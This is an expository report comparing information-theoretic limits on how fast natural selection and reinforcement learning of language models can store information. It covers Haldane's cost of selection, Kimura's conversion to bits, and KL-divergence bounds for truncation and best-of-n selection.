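# Information-theoretic limits on the rate of adaptation: natural selection and reinforcement learning compared

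## The claim, and three things that "bits" can mean

Natural selection changes a population over generations through inherited differences in survival and reproduction. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models (programs that produce text in small units, or tokens) now rely on it heavily to train models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer.

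Natural selection and reinforcement learning both work through trials that reveal little more than success or failure. An animal's early death does not show which of its genes was at fault. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a language model that spends 10,000 tokens on a problem and gets it wrong learns only that it got it wrong. How fast such a process can put useful information into a genome or a model is a question for information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Biologists have argued about the question for natural selection since 1957, when the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many deaths it takes for a population to replace one version of a gene with another. Machine-learning researchers had been studying it for reinforcement learning for some years when, in 2025, several writers applied it to the training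 of large language models. People in both fields have arrived at "about one bit", which might suggest that selection and reinforcement learning are narrow channels of the same kind.

### The vocabulary

Members of a population differ at many positions, or sites, in the genome. The alternative versions of a site are called alleles. If 30 of the 100 genome copies in a population carry allele A at some site, A has a frequency of 0.3. An allele reaches fixation when it has displaced all others at its site, so A is fixed when all 100 copies carry it. Selection can cause fixation, but so can genetic drift, the change in allele frequencies due to chance in who reproduces. If A has a frequency of 0.5 among 100 copies and neither allele has an advantage, the next generation will typically hold between 45 and 55 copies of A, and the frequency will keep changing at random until one allele is lost. Recombination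 mixes two parents' genomes in their offspring. Suppose a mother carries favourable alleles at two sites and the father at two others. If each site is inherited independently, with an equal chance of coming from either parent, one child in 16 on average gets all four.

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses what to do. For a language model, it is a probability for every possible output. If the question is 7 × 8, for example, the policy might give 56 a probability of 0.6 and 54 a probability of 0.4. An episode is one complete attempt, from the question to the end of the answer. The reward is the score for that attempt, such as 1 for 56 and 0 for anything else. The pass rate *p* is the probability that an episode earns a reward of 1, which is 0.6 here.

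Policy gradient methods make each sampled output more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Suppose a model attempts a problem 32 times and passes 8 times. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, the update pushes each success up with weight 0.75 and each of the 24 failures down with weight 0.25. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used this baseline with 32 attempts per problem.

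In this report, a trial is one scored attempt, either an individual's life, scored by whether it reproduces, or an episode that ends in a reward. A round is one generation of selection or one update of the model from a batch of episodes. A population of 100 completes 100 trials per round.

Then there is the information theory. A bit is what it takes to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it arrives, and for a verdict that comes out "pass" with probability *p* it is

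$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A verdict carries less information when its outcome is more predictable. Its entropy is 1 bit at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9, and 0.08 bits at 0.01.

Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is right half the time and a grader reports the truth nine times in ten. Each grade has an entropy of 1 bit but gives only 0.53 bits of information about whether the answer was right. The rest of the entropy comes from the grader's mistakes.

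KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution *q* has moved from a distribution *p*:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical, 0.19 bits for a move from 50:50 to 75:25, and 1 bit for a move from 50:50 to 100:0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

### Received, shifted, stored

All of these are measured in bits, but the word refers to at least three different quantities in arguments about selection and reinforcement learning, and this causes much of the confusion.

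One meaning is the information the learner receives from the verdict. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward information, or what the learner finds out from the reward that it could not already predict. It cannot exceed the entropy of the reward, so a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, and less when passing and failing are not equally likely. An individual organism's fate is also a verdict, and it can provide slightly more information because an organism can leave two offspring or ten. The information an agent receives also differs from the information it keeps. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) treats what information an agent should seek and what it should retain as separate questions.

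Another is the shift in the distribution of individuals or outputs. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an expository essay on the information theory of evolution, starts from the rule that selection multiplies the share of each type by its fitness and then rescales so that the shares add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\bar w},$$

where $w_i$ is the fitness of type *i* and $\bar w$ the population's average. With two types at 50:50 and fitnesses of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the new shares are 75:25, which is the shift of 0.19 bits from above. (The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the old shares as the prior belief and fitness as the evidence.) In a real population of 100 the next generation will not contain exactly 75 of the fitter type, because drift intervenes. The essay treats drift as noise on a line, and asks for the mutual information between the frequency that selection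 prescribes and the frequency that the population ends up with. The KL divergence applies just as well to a policy: write down the probability of each output before and after an update, and compute.

The third meaning is the information stored in the genome or the weights (a model's adjustable numbers). A shift alone does not show that information has been stored, because shifts also happen by chance. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) therefore compares the distribution of outcomes under selection with the distribution that the same mutation and drift would produce without selection. The stored information is the KL divergence between the two. If evolution were replayed many times from the same start, every replay would end with the same letter at a site that selection fully determines, while the letter at a site that selection does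 not affect would vary randomly between replays. DNA has four letters, so if selection fully determines *n* sites and the baseline is random DNA, the stored information is 2*n* bits.

### One site, from 50:50 to fixed

In a population of 100 individuals with one genome copy each, 50 carry allele A and 50 carry allele a. No new mutations arise, and some generations later all 100 carry A. How many bits does this change amount to?

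The shares have moved from 50:50 to 100:0, so the population has shifted by one bit, whatever caused the change. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses a similar measure. If one species has a 50:50 mixture of blue and brown eyes and another has only blue, Worden counts the second as one bit ahead. His measure depends only on how a trait varies across the species, so the difference would be one bit even if the brown-eyed individuals had died out by chance.

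The stored information depends on what would have happened without selection. Drift would eventually have fixed one of the two alleles, and that allele would have been A in half of the replays. If A's advantage is so large that it is fixed in every replay, selection has stored one bit. If the advantage is about 1%, A is fixed in roughly three-quarters of the replays and the stored information is 0.19 bits, even though A is just as fixed in the replay we observe. If A has no advantage, selection stores no information.

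| What lay behind the fixation of A | Shift in this population | Stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Selection strong enough that A always wins | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| An advantage of about 1%; A wins 3 replays in 4 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| Drift alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The information received is harder to quantify because it depends on who receives it and what they want to know. Suppose every carrier of allele a dies in the first generation. An observer who can see the genotypes, and who thought beforehand that the environment was equally likely to favour either allele, learns which one it favours from the first death. That is one bit, and the other 49 deaths add nothing. For the same deaths, an observer who cannot see the genotypes and wants to record which 50 individuals died needs about 96 bits.

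The number of bits also depends on A's starting frequency. Had A begun as a single copy among 100, drift alone would have fixed it in only one replay out of 100. By the formula of Hledík and colleagues, selection that makes A win every time then stores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Recording which of two alleles is at the site would take only one bit in a computer file, but these bits measure how improbable the outcome would have been without selection. The surplus does not last if mutation keeps flipping the site in both directions at equal rates, because the baseline then settles at 50:50 and the site can hold at most one bit. In one of their simulations, with 40 individuals and an advantage of 5%, the site stayed below one bit because mutation kept reintroducing the worse allele.

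Reinforcement learning has the same three counts. If a model starts out undecided between two answers and ends up always giving the right one, its outputs have shifted by one bit. Its first reward carried one bit, but by the time its pass rate is 0.9, a further reward carries at most 0.47 bits. Finding the stored information would require rerunning the training many times with the real reward, and many times with the reward switched off or replaced by coin tosses. Some of the coin-toss runs may reach the right answer anyway, as drift sometimes fixes a good allele, so only the difference between the two sets of runs counts as stored. Nobody can tabulate a distribution over billions of weights, but the model's behaviour can be compared across reruns. Hledík and colleagues show that the information visible in an organism's traits can never exceed the information in its genotype. The same inequality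 holds for a model's outputs and its weights, so a difference in behaviour between the two sets of runs gives a lower limit on the information stored in the weights.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that both processes are narrow channels rests on four premises:

1. Natural selection supplies about one bit per generation.
2. A pass-or-fail reward supplies about one bit per episode.
3. The two figures measure the same thing.
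4. A small figure means that little can be written into the genome or the model.

Estimates of the biological figure go back at least to Kimura (1961). *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance, and estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits of it in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. Worden, restating a result he first published in 1995, puts the long-run gain in useful design information on the order of one bit per generation. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives one bit per generation as the most that a mammalian gene pool can acquire. The best-known dissenter is the physicist David MacKay, who in 1999 found that a population with recombination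 could gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits, or around 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits. MacKay was counting how many positions were in their favourable state, which is a further meaning of "bits", distinct from stored information.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the maximum information from reinforcement learning at one bit per pass-or-fail episode. Thinking Machines describes the amount as O(1), meaning that it does not grow with the length of the episode. In the documentation for its TRL training library, Hugging Face has since cited the figure of roughly one bit per episode as a reason to train with few parameters.

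The least argued premise is that the two figures measure the same thing. Even their wording doesn't match, because a generation covers every individual alive, while an episode is a single trial. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his one bit applies to the whole gene pool, not to each organism. *Selection As Noisy Channel* comes closest to connecting the two, since it aims to apply the selection picture to neural networks, but it leaves the correspondence with gradient-based training to future work.

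People draw different conclusions from how small the number is. Worden infers that the human brain has gained very little design information in the past two million years, compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. Yudkowsky combined the limit with the rate of copying errors to argue that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes, but he later added a note saying that his own simulation had failed to reproduce the result and asking readers not to cite that calculation. Thinking Machines conclude that a very small set of added parameters can store everything a typical run of reinforcement learning can teach, though this leaves open how much the model's behaviour changes. Ord guesses that models will still become very good at the tasks they train on, but will lack breadth because of the shortage of information. He cautions that one bit is the most a model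 could learn from an episode, and that how useful a bit is depends on what it is about.

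## Haldane's cost of selection and Kimura's conversion of it into bits

Haldane (1957) set out the oldest limit on the rate of adaptation in *The cost of natural selection*. He measured it in deaths, and no one expressed it in bits until three years later. He started from a problem familiar to cattle breeders. Cows have so few calves that a breeder cannot discard even half of the females, although perhaps only one in a hundred has all the qualities the breeder wants. Haldane thought that the same problem limits natural selection.

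The paper (reprinted in full in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990) uses the peppered moth as its example. When soot blackened the tree trunks of industrial England, birds ate so many of the pale moths that the frequency of the pale form could halve in a single day. If ten other independently inherited traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the original type, or one in 1,024, would have survived. The species would presumably have died out, although it could easily have survived ten episodes of equally strong selection in ten different centuries.

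### How many deaths a substitution takes

A substitution is the replacement of one allele by another throughout a population. The simplest case is a haploid organism, which has one copy of its genome. A fraction *p* of the population carries the favoured allele A, and the rest carry a. Carriers of a survive to breed at 1 − *s* times the rate of carriers of A. Haldane counted as selective deaths only those that carriers of a would have escaped if they had carried A. In one generation, these make up a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population. If 900 of 1,000 individuals carry a and *s* is 0.1, there are 90 selective deaths.

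The cost *D* is the sum of these fractions over all the generations it takes for A to replace a. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, give the shortest derivation. When selection is fairly weak, the frequency of A grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p),$$

so a short time *dt* can be written as *dp*/[*s p*(1 − *p*)]. Putting this into the sum gives

$$D = \int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0},$$

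where *p*₀ is the frequency at which A started. The strength of selection has cancelled out. Strong selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner, and the total is the same. It is also the same if *s* changes along the way, provided that A keeps its advantage.

The cost depends only weakly on A's starting frequency. It is 4.6 times the population size if A starts at 1 in 100, 9.2 times if it starts at 1 in 10,000, and 13.8 times if it starts at 1 in a million. The formula overstates the cost when selection is very strong. If carriers of a are half as fit as carriers of A, the cost is about a quarter lower than the formula gives. If a is lethal, all its carriers die in the first generation and *D* is just under 1.

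Cows, moths and people are diploid, with two copies of the genome, so an individual can be AA, Aa or aa. Let their fitnesses be 1, 1 − λ*s* and 1 − *s*. If λ is 0, A is dominant, meaning that one copy gives the full benefit. If λ is 1, A is recessive, and an individual needs two copies to benefit at all. For λ below 1, Haldane found

$$D = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{1}{p_0} + \lambda\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right].$$

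He assumed that about 1 individual in 10,000 showed the favoured trait before selection began. If the allele A is dominant, its starting frequency is then about 1 in 20,000, because each individual has two copies of the gene and only one needs to be A. If A is fully recessive, its starting frequency is 1 in 100, because both copies must be A.

| Case | Cost *D* | *p*₀ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haploid, or diploid with A dominant | ln(1/*p*₀) | 1/20,000 | 9.9 |
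| No dominance (λ = 1/2) | 2 ln(1/*p*₀) | 1/20,000 | 19.8 |
| A partly recessive (λ = 3/4) | 4 ln(1/*p*₀) − 3.3 | 1/20,000 | 36 |
| A mostly recessive (λ = 0.9) | 10 ln(1/*p*₀) − 19.8 | 1/20,000 | 79 |
| A fully recessive (λ = 1) | 1/*p*₀ + ln(1/*p*₀) | 1/100 | 105 |

The cost of selection is high when the favoured allele, A, is recessive, because nearly all copies of a rare allele are in Aa individuals, who benefit little from it. The aa individuals keep dying while A hardly spreads. Haldane concluded that the cost is usually between 10 and 100 times the population size, and took 30 times as a representative value.

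### From 30 to 300 generations

If a population completes one substitution every *n* generations, and each has a cost of 30, the cost per generation is 30/*n*. Haldane compared this with what he called the intensity of selection, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the best genotype's survival rate to the average survival rate. His example was birth weight in a London district, where 98.5% of babies of the best weight survived the first month, compared with 95.5% of all babies. The intensity is ln(0.985/0.955), or about 0.03.

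One substitution every 43 generations would require a selection intensity of 0.69, which would make the average individual half as fit as the best. One every 7.5 generations would leave average fitness at 2% of the best, which Haldane thought hardly compatible with survival. He considered an intensity of about 0.1 more typical. Setting 30/*n* = 0.1 gives one substitution every *n* = 300 generations.

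Haldane derived the formula for the cost, but his figure of 300 generations also depends on a judgement about how much selective mortality species usually undergo. He checked the figure against the fossil record. If two related species differ at 1,000 sites, it implies that they took at least 300,000 generations to diverge, and one review of the fossils had estimated that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to form. The comparison is loose because the number of sites was a guess. Haldane ended by saying that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision", but later authors still used his 10% as if it were an upper limit.

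Haldane also asked whether a population could reduce the total number of deaths by selecting several alleles at once. Suppose that three favourable mutations each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 in a population of 10¹² bacteria. About one bacterium will carry all three, and its descendants could take over. The cost of that takeover is ln(10¹²), or 27.6, which is three times the 9.2 for a single mutation. Selecting the three together may be quicker than selecting them one after another, but the total cost is the same, because costs add when probabilities multiply. Information adds in the same way.

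### Kimura's conversion

Drift alone would fix an allele that starts at a frequency of *p*₀ with probability *p*₀. By Kimura's definition of genetic information, a substitution that selection makes certain is therefore worth log₂(1/*p*₀) bits. In a haploid population it costs ln(1/*p*₀). The two differ only in the base of the logarithm, so the number of bits is the cost divided by ln 2. The same holds for rates. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, a paper in Japanese with an English summary, wrote

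$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L_e,$$

where *H* is the information gained per generation and *L*ₑ is the substitutional load, his name for Haldane's cost per generation.

In each generation, selection multiplies the frequency of allele *A* by its relative fitness, *w*_A/*w̄*, and over the whole substitution these factors must multiply to 1/*p*₀. Each doubling of the frequency is one bit and adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the cost. Kimura measured the load in Malthusian parameters, which are logarithms of growth rates, and on that scale this relation holds even when allele *a* is lethal. All the deaths then occur in one generation, but the few survivors must multiply by a factor of 1/*p*₀ to refill the population.

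In a haploid population of one million in which 50 individuals carry A, *p*₀ is 1/20,000. The cost is ln 20,000, or 9.9, which means 9.9 million selective deaths. The substitution corresponds to log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits, so each bit requires about 690,000 deaths. More than half of the deaths occur before A reaches a frequency of 1%. If 10% of the population dies selectively in each generation, one substitution can occur every 99 generations, which gives 0.14 bits per generation. With Haldane's cost of 30, a substitution takes 300 generations, and the rate is 0.05 bits per generation.

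Kimura's own estimate was higher, at 0.29 bits per generation. He took *L*ₑ to be 0.199, which he derived from his own hypothesis, the principle of minimum genetic load. It holds that evolution adjusts the mutation rate and the degree of dominance until harmful mutations and ongoing substitutions together reduce fitness as little as possible. The calculation also used Haldane's rate of one substitution per 300 generations. The predicted mutation rate and dominance agreed fairly well with measurements in fruit flies, which is some support for the principle, but the 0.29 bits still depends on Haldane's substitution rate, which was a guess.

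Another problem is that 0.29 bits per generation, at one substitution per 300 generations, comes to about 87 bits per substitution, six times the 14.3 bits in the example above. The load of 0.199 implies a cost of 60 per substitution. With a starting frequency of 1 in 20,000, Haldane's formula gives a cost that high only when the favoured allele is largely recessive. Recessiveness raises the number of deaths without making the allele any rarer at the start, so the extra deaths do not correspond to extra improbability, but dividing the load by ln 2 still converts them into bits.

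Kimura used the same load in his 1961 paper, and his total of about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian follows from it if a generation lasts about a year. He noted that the physicist Walter Elsasser had estimated that the human organism contains between 10⁷ and 10⁹ bits of information. At 14.3 bits per substitution, Kimura's total would be below 2 × 10⁷ bits. The calculation also leaves out drift, and Hledík and colleagues found a much looser limit for finite populations under weak selection.

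### Too many substitutions

Biologists could soon count substitutions directly by comparing the same protein in different species. From haemoglobin and two other proteins, Kimura, in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids changes by one amino acid every 28 million years. Such a chain is encoded by 300 pairs of DNA letters, and a mammalian genome has about 4 billion pairs. If the whole genome changes at the same rate, a mammal population substitutes one pair roughly every two years. On Kimura's figures, that is about two per generation, compared with Haldane's limit of one per 300 generations.

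At a cost of 30 each, two substitutions per generation would produce a load of 60. The best genotype would then have to leave e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as many offspring as the average individual. Kimura wrote that no mammal could tolerate such a load. He concluded that most of the substitutions must have almost no effect on fitness and have spread by drift, which requires no selective deaths. This was a founding argument of the neutral theory of molecular evolution. The argument also implies that most of the change in DNA sequences stores no information.

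The conflict between the protein data and the limit became known as Haldane's dilemma. Kimura accepted the limit and proposed that most substitutions were neutral, but others thought the limit itself was wrong.

Warren Ewens objected to the comparison with the best genotype. The individual who would have to leave 10²⁶ times the average number of offspring carries the favourable allele at every site where a substitution is under way. If there are 100 such sites, each with a favourable allele at a frequency of 0.5, the chance that an individual has all of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. No such individual has ever lived, so no individual has to leave that many offspring.

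Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, explain what Ewens did instead, which was to estimate the fitness of the best individual likely to exist. Each substitution in progress adds *s*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in fitness, and over its whole course these contributions add up to *s*. With one substitution every *n* generations, the variance at any time is therefore about *s*/*n*. In a population of a million, the fittest individual is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If Haldane's 10% applies to that individual's advantage, then

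$$4.9\sqrt{s/n} = 0.1.$$

For *s* = 0.01 this gives one substitution about every 24 generations, and for smaller *s* substitutions can come faster. If each contributes 14.3 bits, the rate is 0.6 bits per generation, twelve times the rate implied by Haldane's figure of one substitution per 300 generations. Ewens's objection therefore undermines the estimate of how many substitutions can happen, but doesn't affect Kimura's value for a single one.

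### Competition for limited places

Another objection is that most young animals and plants die anyway. Suppose an island has room for 100 adults, and each leaves 20 young. Of these 2,000 young, 1,900 will die, however their genes differ. If carriers of A are better at winning the 100 places, A can spread without any extra deaths, and the population stays at 100. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, an unfit individual dies even if there is room for it. *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, a chapter of the online textbook *Frozen Evolution*, states the objection in its title.

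Haldane had already pointed out that a moderate loss of reproductive capacity hardly affects a population's density where overcrowding controls its size. But he thought the same loss could wipe out a species at the edges of its range, where climate rather than crowding controls its numbers.

Kimura and Crow accepted that competition usually keeps population size constant, but argued that the cost remains. In their view, it measures how much reproductive excess (the young produced beyond those needed to replace the adults) selection requires. A population with too little excess makes its substitutions more slowly, without necessarily shrinking, and may eventually lose out to a species that evolves faster. The mathematician William Feller had argued that the cost could be much smaller if one tracks the actual numbers of each type. Kimura and Crow gave him a similar answer, replying that Haldane's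 question was about proportions in a population of stable size.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it turns a general limit into one that depends on the species. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein later worked out the consequence for haploid populations. If each adult produces *b* young that are exposed to selection, the shortest possible interval between substitutions is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{\ln b}.$$

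Haldane's 10% corresponds to *b* = 1.1, and with *p*₀ = 1/10,000 the interval is 97 generations. On the island, where *b* is 20, it would be about three generations if every death depended on the alleles being selected. In practice, accidents and disease remove much of the excess before selection can act on it. Matheson and colleagues conclude that the speed limit has no general expression, because it depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding has reduced the population.

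### Deaths that count at many sites

Nei and Felsenstein avoided the imaginary best genotype, but they still treated sites as independent and added up the deaths required for each one. In 1968 John Maynard Smith and John Sved questioned whether these deaths should be added. Maynard Smith considered truncation selection, in which the least fit half of the population dies each generation. An individual in that half tends to have unfavourable alleles at many sites, so its death advances many substitutions at once.

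When selection acts on many sites at once, the total cost can be much lower than the sum of Haldane's costs for each site. Suppose that a haploid population has 100 sites of equal effect, each with a favourable allele at a frequency of 0.5, and that the alleles are well mixed. Individuals carry 50 favourable alleles on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Removing the bottom half raises the average to 54, so the frequency at each site rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Haldane's formula gives a cost of ln(0.54/0.50), or 0.077, per site, and 7.7 for all 100. Removing half the population has an actual cost of only ln 2, or 0.69.

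Maynard Smith assumed that the surviving half could always restore the population. Matheson and colleagues therefore find it unclear how much of his faster rate came from fitness depending on many sites together and how much from unlimited reproduction. Kimura and Crow found that interaction between sites can raise the cost. For two independent substitutions that both start at a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the cost is 13.8. It rises to 56.6 if having both alleles gives a bonus ten times the advantage of either alone. But they measured this cost against individuals with both alleles, who start at one in a million. A population much smaller than a million would probably have no such individuals at the start, so Ewens's criticism applies again.

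Others looked for further ways around the limit. In *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma*, Grant and Flake (1974) pointed to gene interaction, linkage, and population size and structure, and thought the necessary conditions were not unusual in higher organisms. Darlington (1977) compared six hypothetical cases and agreed that Haldane had set the cost too high, but thought it was still heavy enough to keep most species from ever being fully adapted. Kimura continued to defend the limit, and repeated in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995) that mammals cannot greatly exceed one advantageous substitution per 300 generations.

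Hardly anyone had checked the 10% figure before Matheson and colleagues tested it against survival data for *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that geneticists often use. The data covered 517 genotypes in eight sets of growing conditions. In all eight, the proportion of deaths that were selective was much higher than 10%. This shows that 10% is not a biological ceiling, but it does not show how much selective mortality wild populations undergo, because the plants did not grow in natural conditions.

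The argument for neutral evolution has also weakened. Matheson and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that a large share of amino-acid substitutions is adaptive, although some estimates may include neutral alleles that spread only because they were close to a favourable one on the chromosome. The number of bits a mammal gains per generation depends on that share.

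## How far one round of selection can shift a distribution

Removing the less fit half of a population, as in Maynard Smith's example, has a selection cost of ln 2, or one bit by Kimura's conversion. The survivors' distribution also differs from the original by exactly one bit. This result holds for any trait in a large population and for the outputs of a language model.

### Keeping the top fraction

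Suppose a breeder keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of a population. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of type *x* before selection. The survivors made up a fraction *q* of the population, so the share of each surviving type grows to *p*(*x*)/*q*, while the share of every other type falls to zero. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this growth factor, which is 1/*q* for every survivor, so

$$D = \sum_{\text{kept } x}\frac{p(x)}{q}\,\log_2\frac{p(x)/q}{p(x)} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

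Keeping the top fraction *q* shifts the distribution by log₂(1/*q*) bits: 1 bit for the top half, 2 bits for the top quarter, and 10 bits for the top 1 in 1,024. How widely the scores vary and how much better the survivors are make no difference. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for a program that generates outputs one at a time until one reaches a set score. If each output has probability *q* of reaching that score, this takes 1/*q* attempts on average.

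The formula assumes that the cutoff does not fall within a group of equal scores. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and a programmer keeps a random third of the correct ones. The formula gives 3.3 bits for keeping 10% of the answers, but the distribution has shifted by only log₂(1/0.3), or 1.7 bits, because choosing randomly among the correct answers does not shift it further.

Any form of selection multiplies each type's share of the population by some factor. The shift in the distribution is the average of the logarithms of these factors, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest one. Hledík and colleagues write this limit as log₂[1/(1 − *L*)], where the load *L* is the fraction by which average fitness falls short of the fittest type present. Under truncation, *L* is 1 − *q* and the shift equals the limit. If the fittest members of a species leave ten times as many offspring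 as the average, one generation of selection can shift the distribution of parents by at most 3.3 bits.

### Keeping the best of n

People who work with language models more often use best-of-n sampling, which means drawing *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. To find the shift, replace each output's score by its rank *u*, the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. If there are no ties, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of *n* outputs has a rank below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Under this density the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*. The shift in nats is therefore

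$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| *n* | Shift from best-of-n | Shift from keeping the top 1/*n* | Chance that the best of *n* is outside the top 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 25% |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 2 bits | 32% |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4 bits | 36% |

Truncation and best-of-*n* discard the same number of outputs, but truncation shifts the distribution further. To keep 100 of 1,600 outputs, truncation takes the best 100 overall. Best-of-16 splits the outputs at random into 100 groups of 16 and keeps the best of each, which may be worse than the second-best output in another group. For groups of size *n*, the difference between the two shifts is (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, which approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits, as *n* grows.

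Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-*n* formula, which several research groups had used as if it were always exact, is only an upper bound on the shift. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers with equal probability, one right and one wrong. The best of *n* answers is wrong only if all *n* are, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The shift stays below 1 bit however large *n* is, while the formula gives 2.65 bits at *n* = 16 and keeps growing with *n*.

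If no two outputs have the same score and none has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the shift by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. This error is negligible for long answers, which a model hardly ever produces twice, but it can be substantial for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives much the same answer every time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to rewards that give different outputs the same score, and showed that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and each score belongs to only one output.

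Ties are common when training language models. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that they occur whenever the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and treats the continuous formula as an approximation in such cases. With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n can at most turn every output into a pass, so the shift cannot exceed log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the pass rate before selection. At a pass rate of 0.25, the limit is 2 bits, and best-of-16 reaches 1.9.

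### From bits to improvement

Breeders measure how much better the selected animals are by the selection intensity, which is the average score of the selected animals minus the average score of all the animals, in standard deviations. If scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the intensity is 0.80 for the top half and 1.27 for the top quarter. With an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top half averages 112 and the top quarter 119.

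The KL divergence sets a limit on this gain. Measure scores *r* from the average in standard deviations, and compare the selected distribution *p*′ with one that multiplies each original share by *e*^(λ*r*) and rescales. For Gaussian scores the rescaling factor is *e*^(−λ²/2). The KL divergence from this comparison distribution to *p*′ cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

$$D(p'\,\|\,p) - \lambda g + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \ge 0,$$

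where *g* is the gain in the average score. This holds for every λ. Setting λ = *g* gives *D* ≥ *g*²/2, or

$$g \le \sqrt{2D},$$

with *D* in nats. The two sides are equal only if selection moves the whole bell curve along without changing its shape. Mroueh proves the same limit for any score whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian.

| Selection | Shift | Gain (standard deviations) | Largest gain possible for that shift |
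|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.28 bits | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Best of 4 | 0.92 bits | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Best of 16 | 2.65 bits | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Top half | 1 bit | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Top quarter | 2 bits | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Top sixteenth | 4 bits | 1.97 | 2.35 |

For the same number of attempts, truncation gives the larger gain, but best-of-n gives more gain per bit of KL divergence. Truncation keeps one output and discards another almost as good, which adds to the KL divergence but barely changes the average. Beirami and colleagues found the same trade-off when they measured how often a selected output beats a new one drawn from the original distribution. The best of 4 wins 80% of the time, while truncation with the same KL divergence, 0.92 bits, wins only about 74% of the time.

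Stricter selection brings diminishing returns because the gain grows only with the square root of the shift, measured in bits. Doubling the gain therefore takes about four times as many bits. Each added bit halves the fraction kept, which doubles the number of candidates needed for each one kept. The first bit raises the average by 0.80 standard deviations, the second by 0.47, the third by 0.38 and the fourth by 0.32. At ten bits, the breeder keeps one animal in 1,024 and the total gain is 3.4 standard deviations.

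This limit assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a model passes a test 1% of the time and a programmer keeps only the passes. The shift is 6.6 bits, for which the Gaussian formula would allow a gain of 3 standard deviations. But if a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the average rises from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 10 standard deviations. Each bit can raise the average by much more than the formula allows when successes are rare and all equally good. For scores with heavier tails than a Gaussian, Mroueh adds a term to the limit that grows in proportion to the KL divergence.

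Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the inequality with an exact value for the largest gain. Training often maximises the average reward minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the original model, where λ is a different quantity from the one in the proof above. At the optimum, the gain equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the original and trained models in both directions. This result agrees exactly with the square-root rule for Gaussian scores, so the correction only matters for other distributions, although the paper presents it as disproving the rule.

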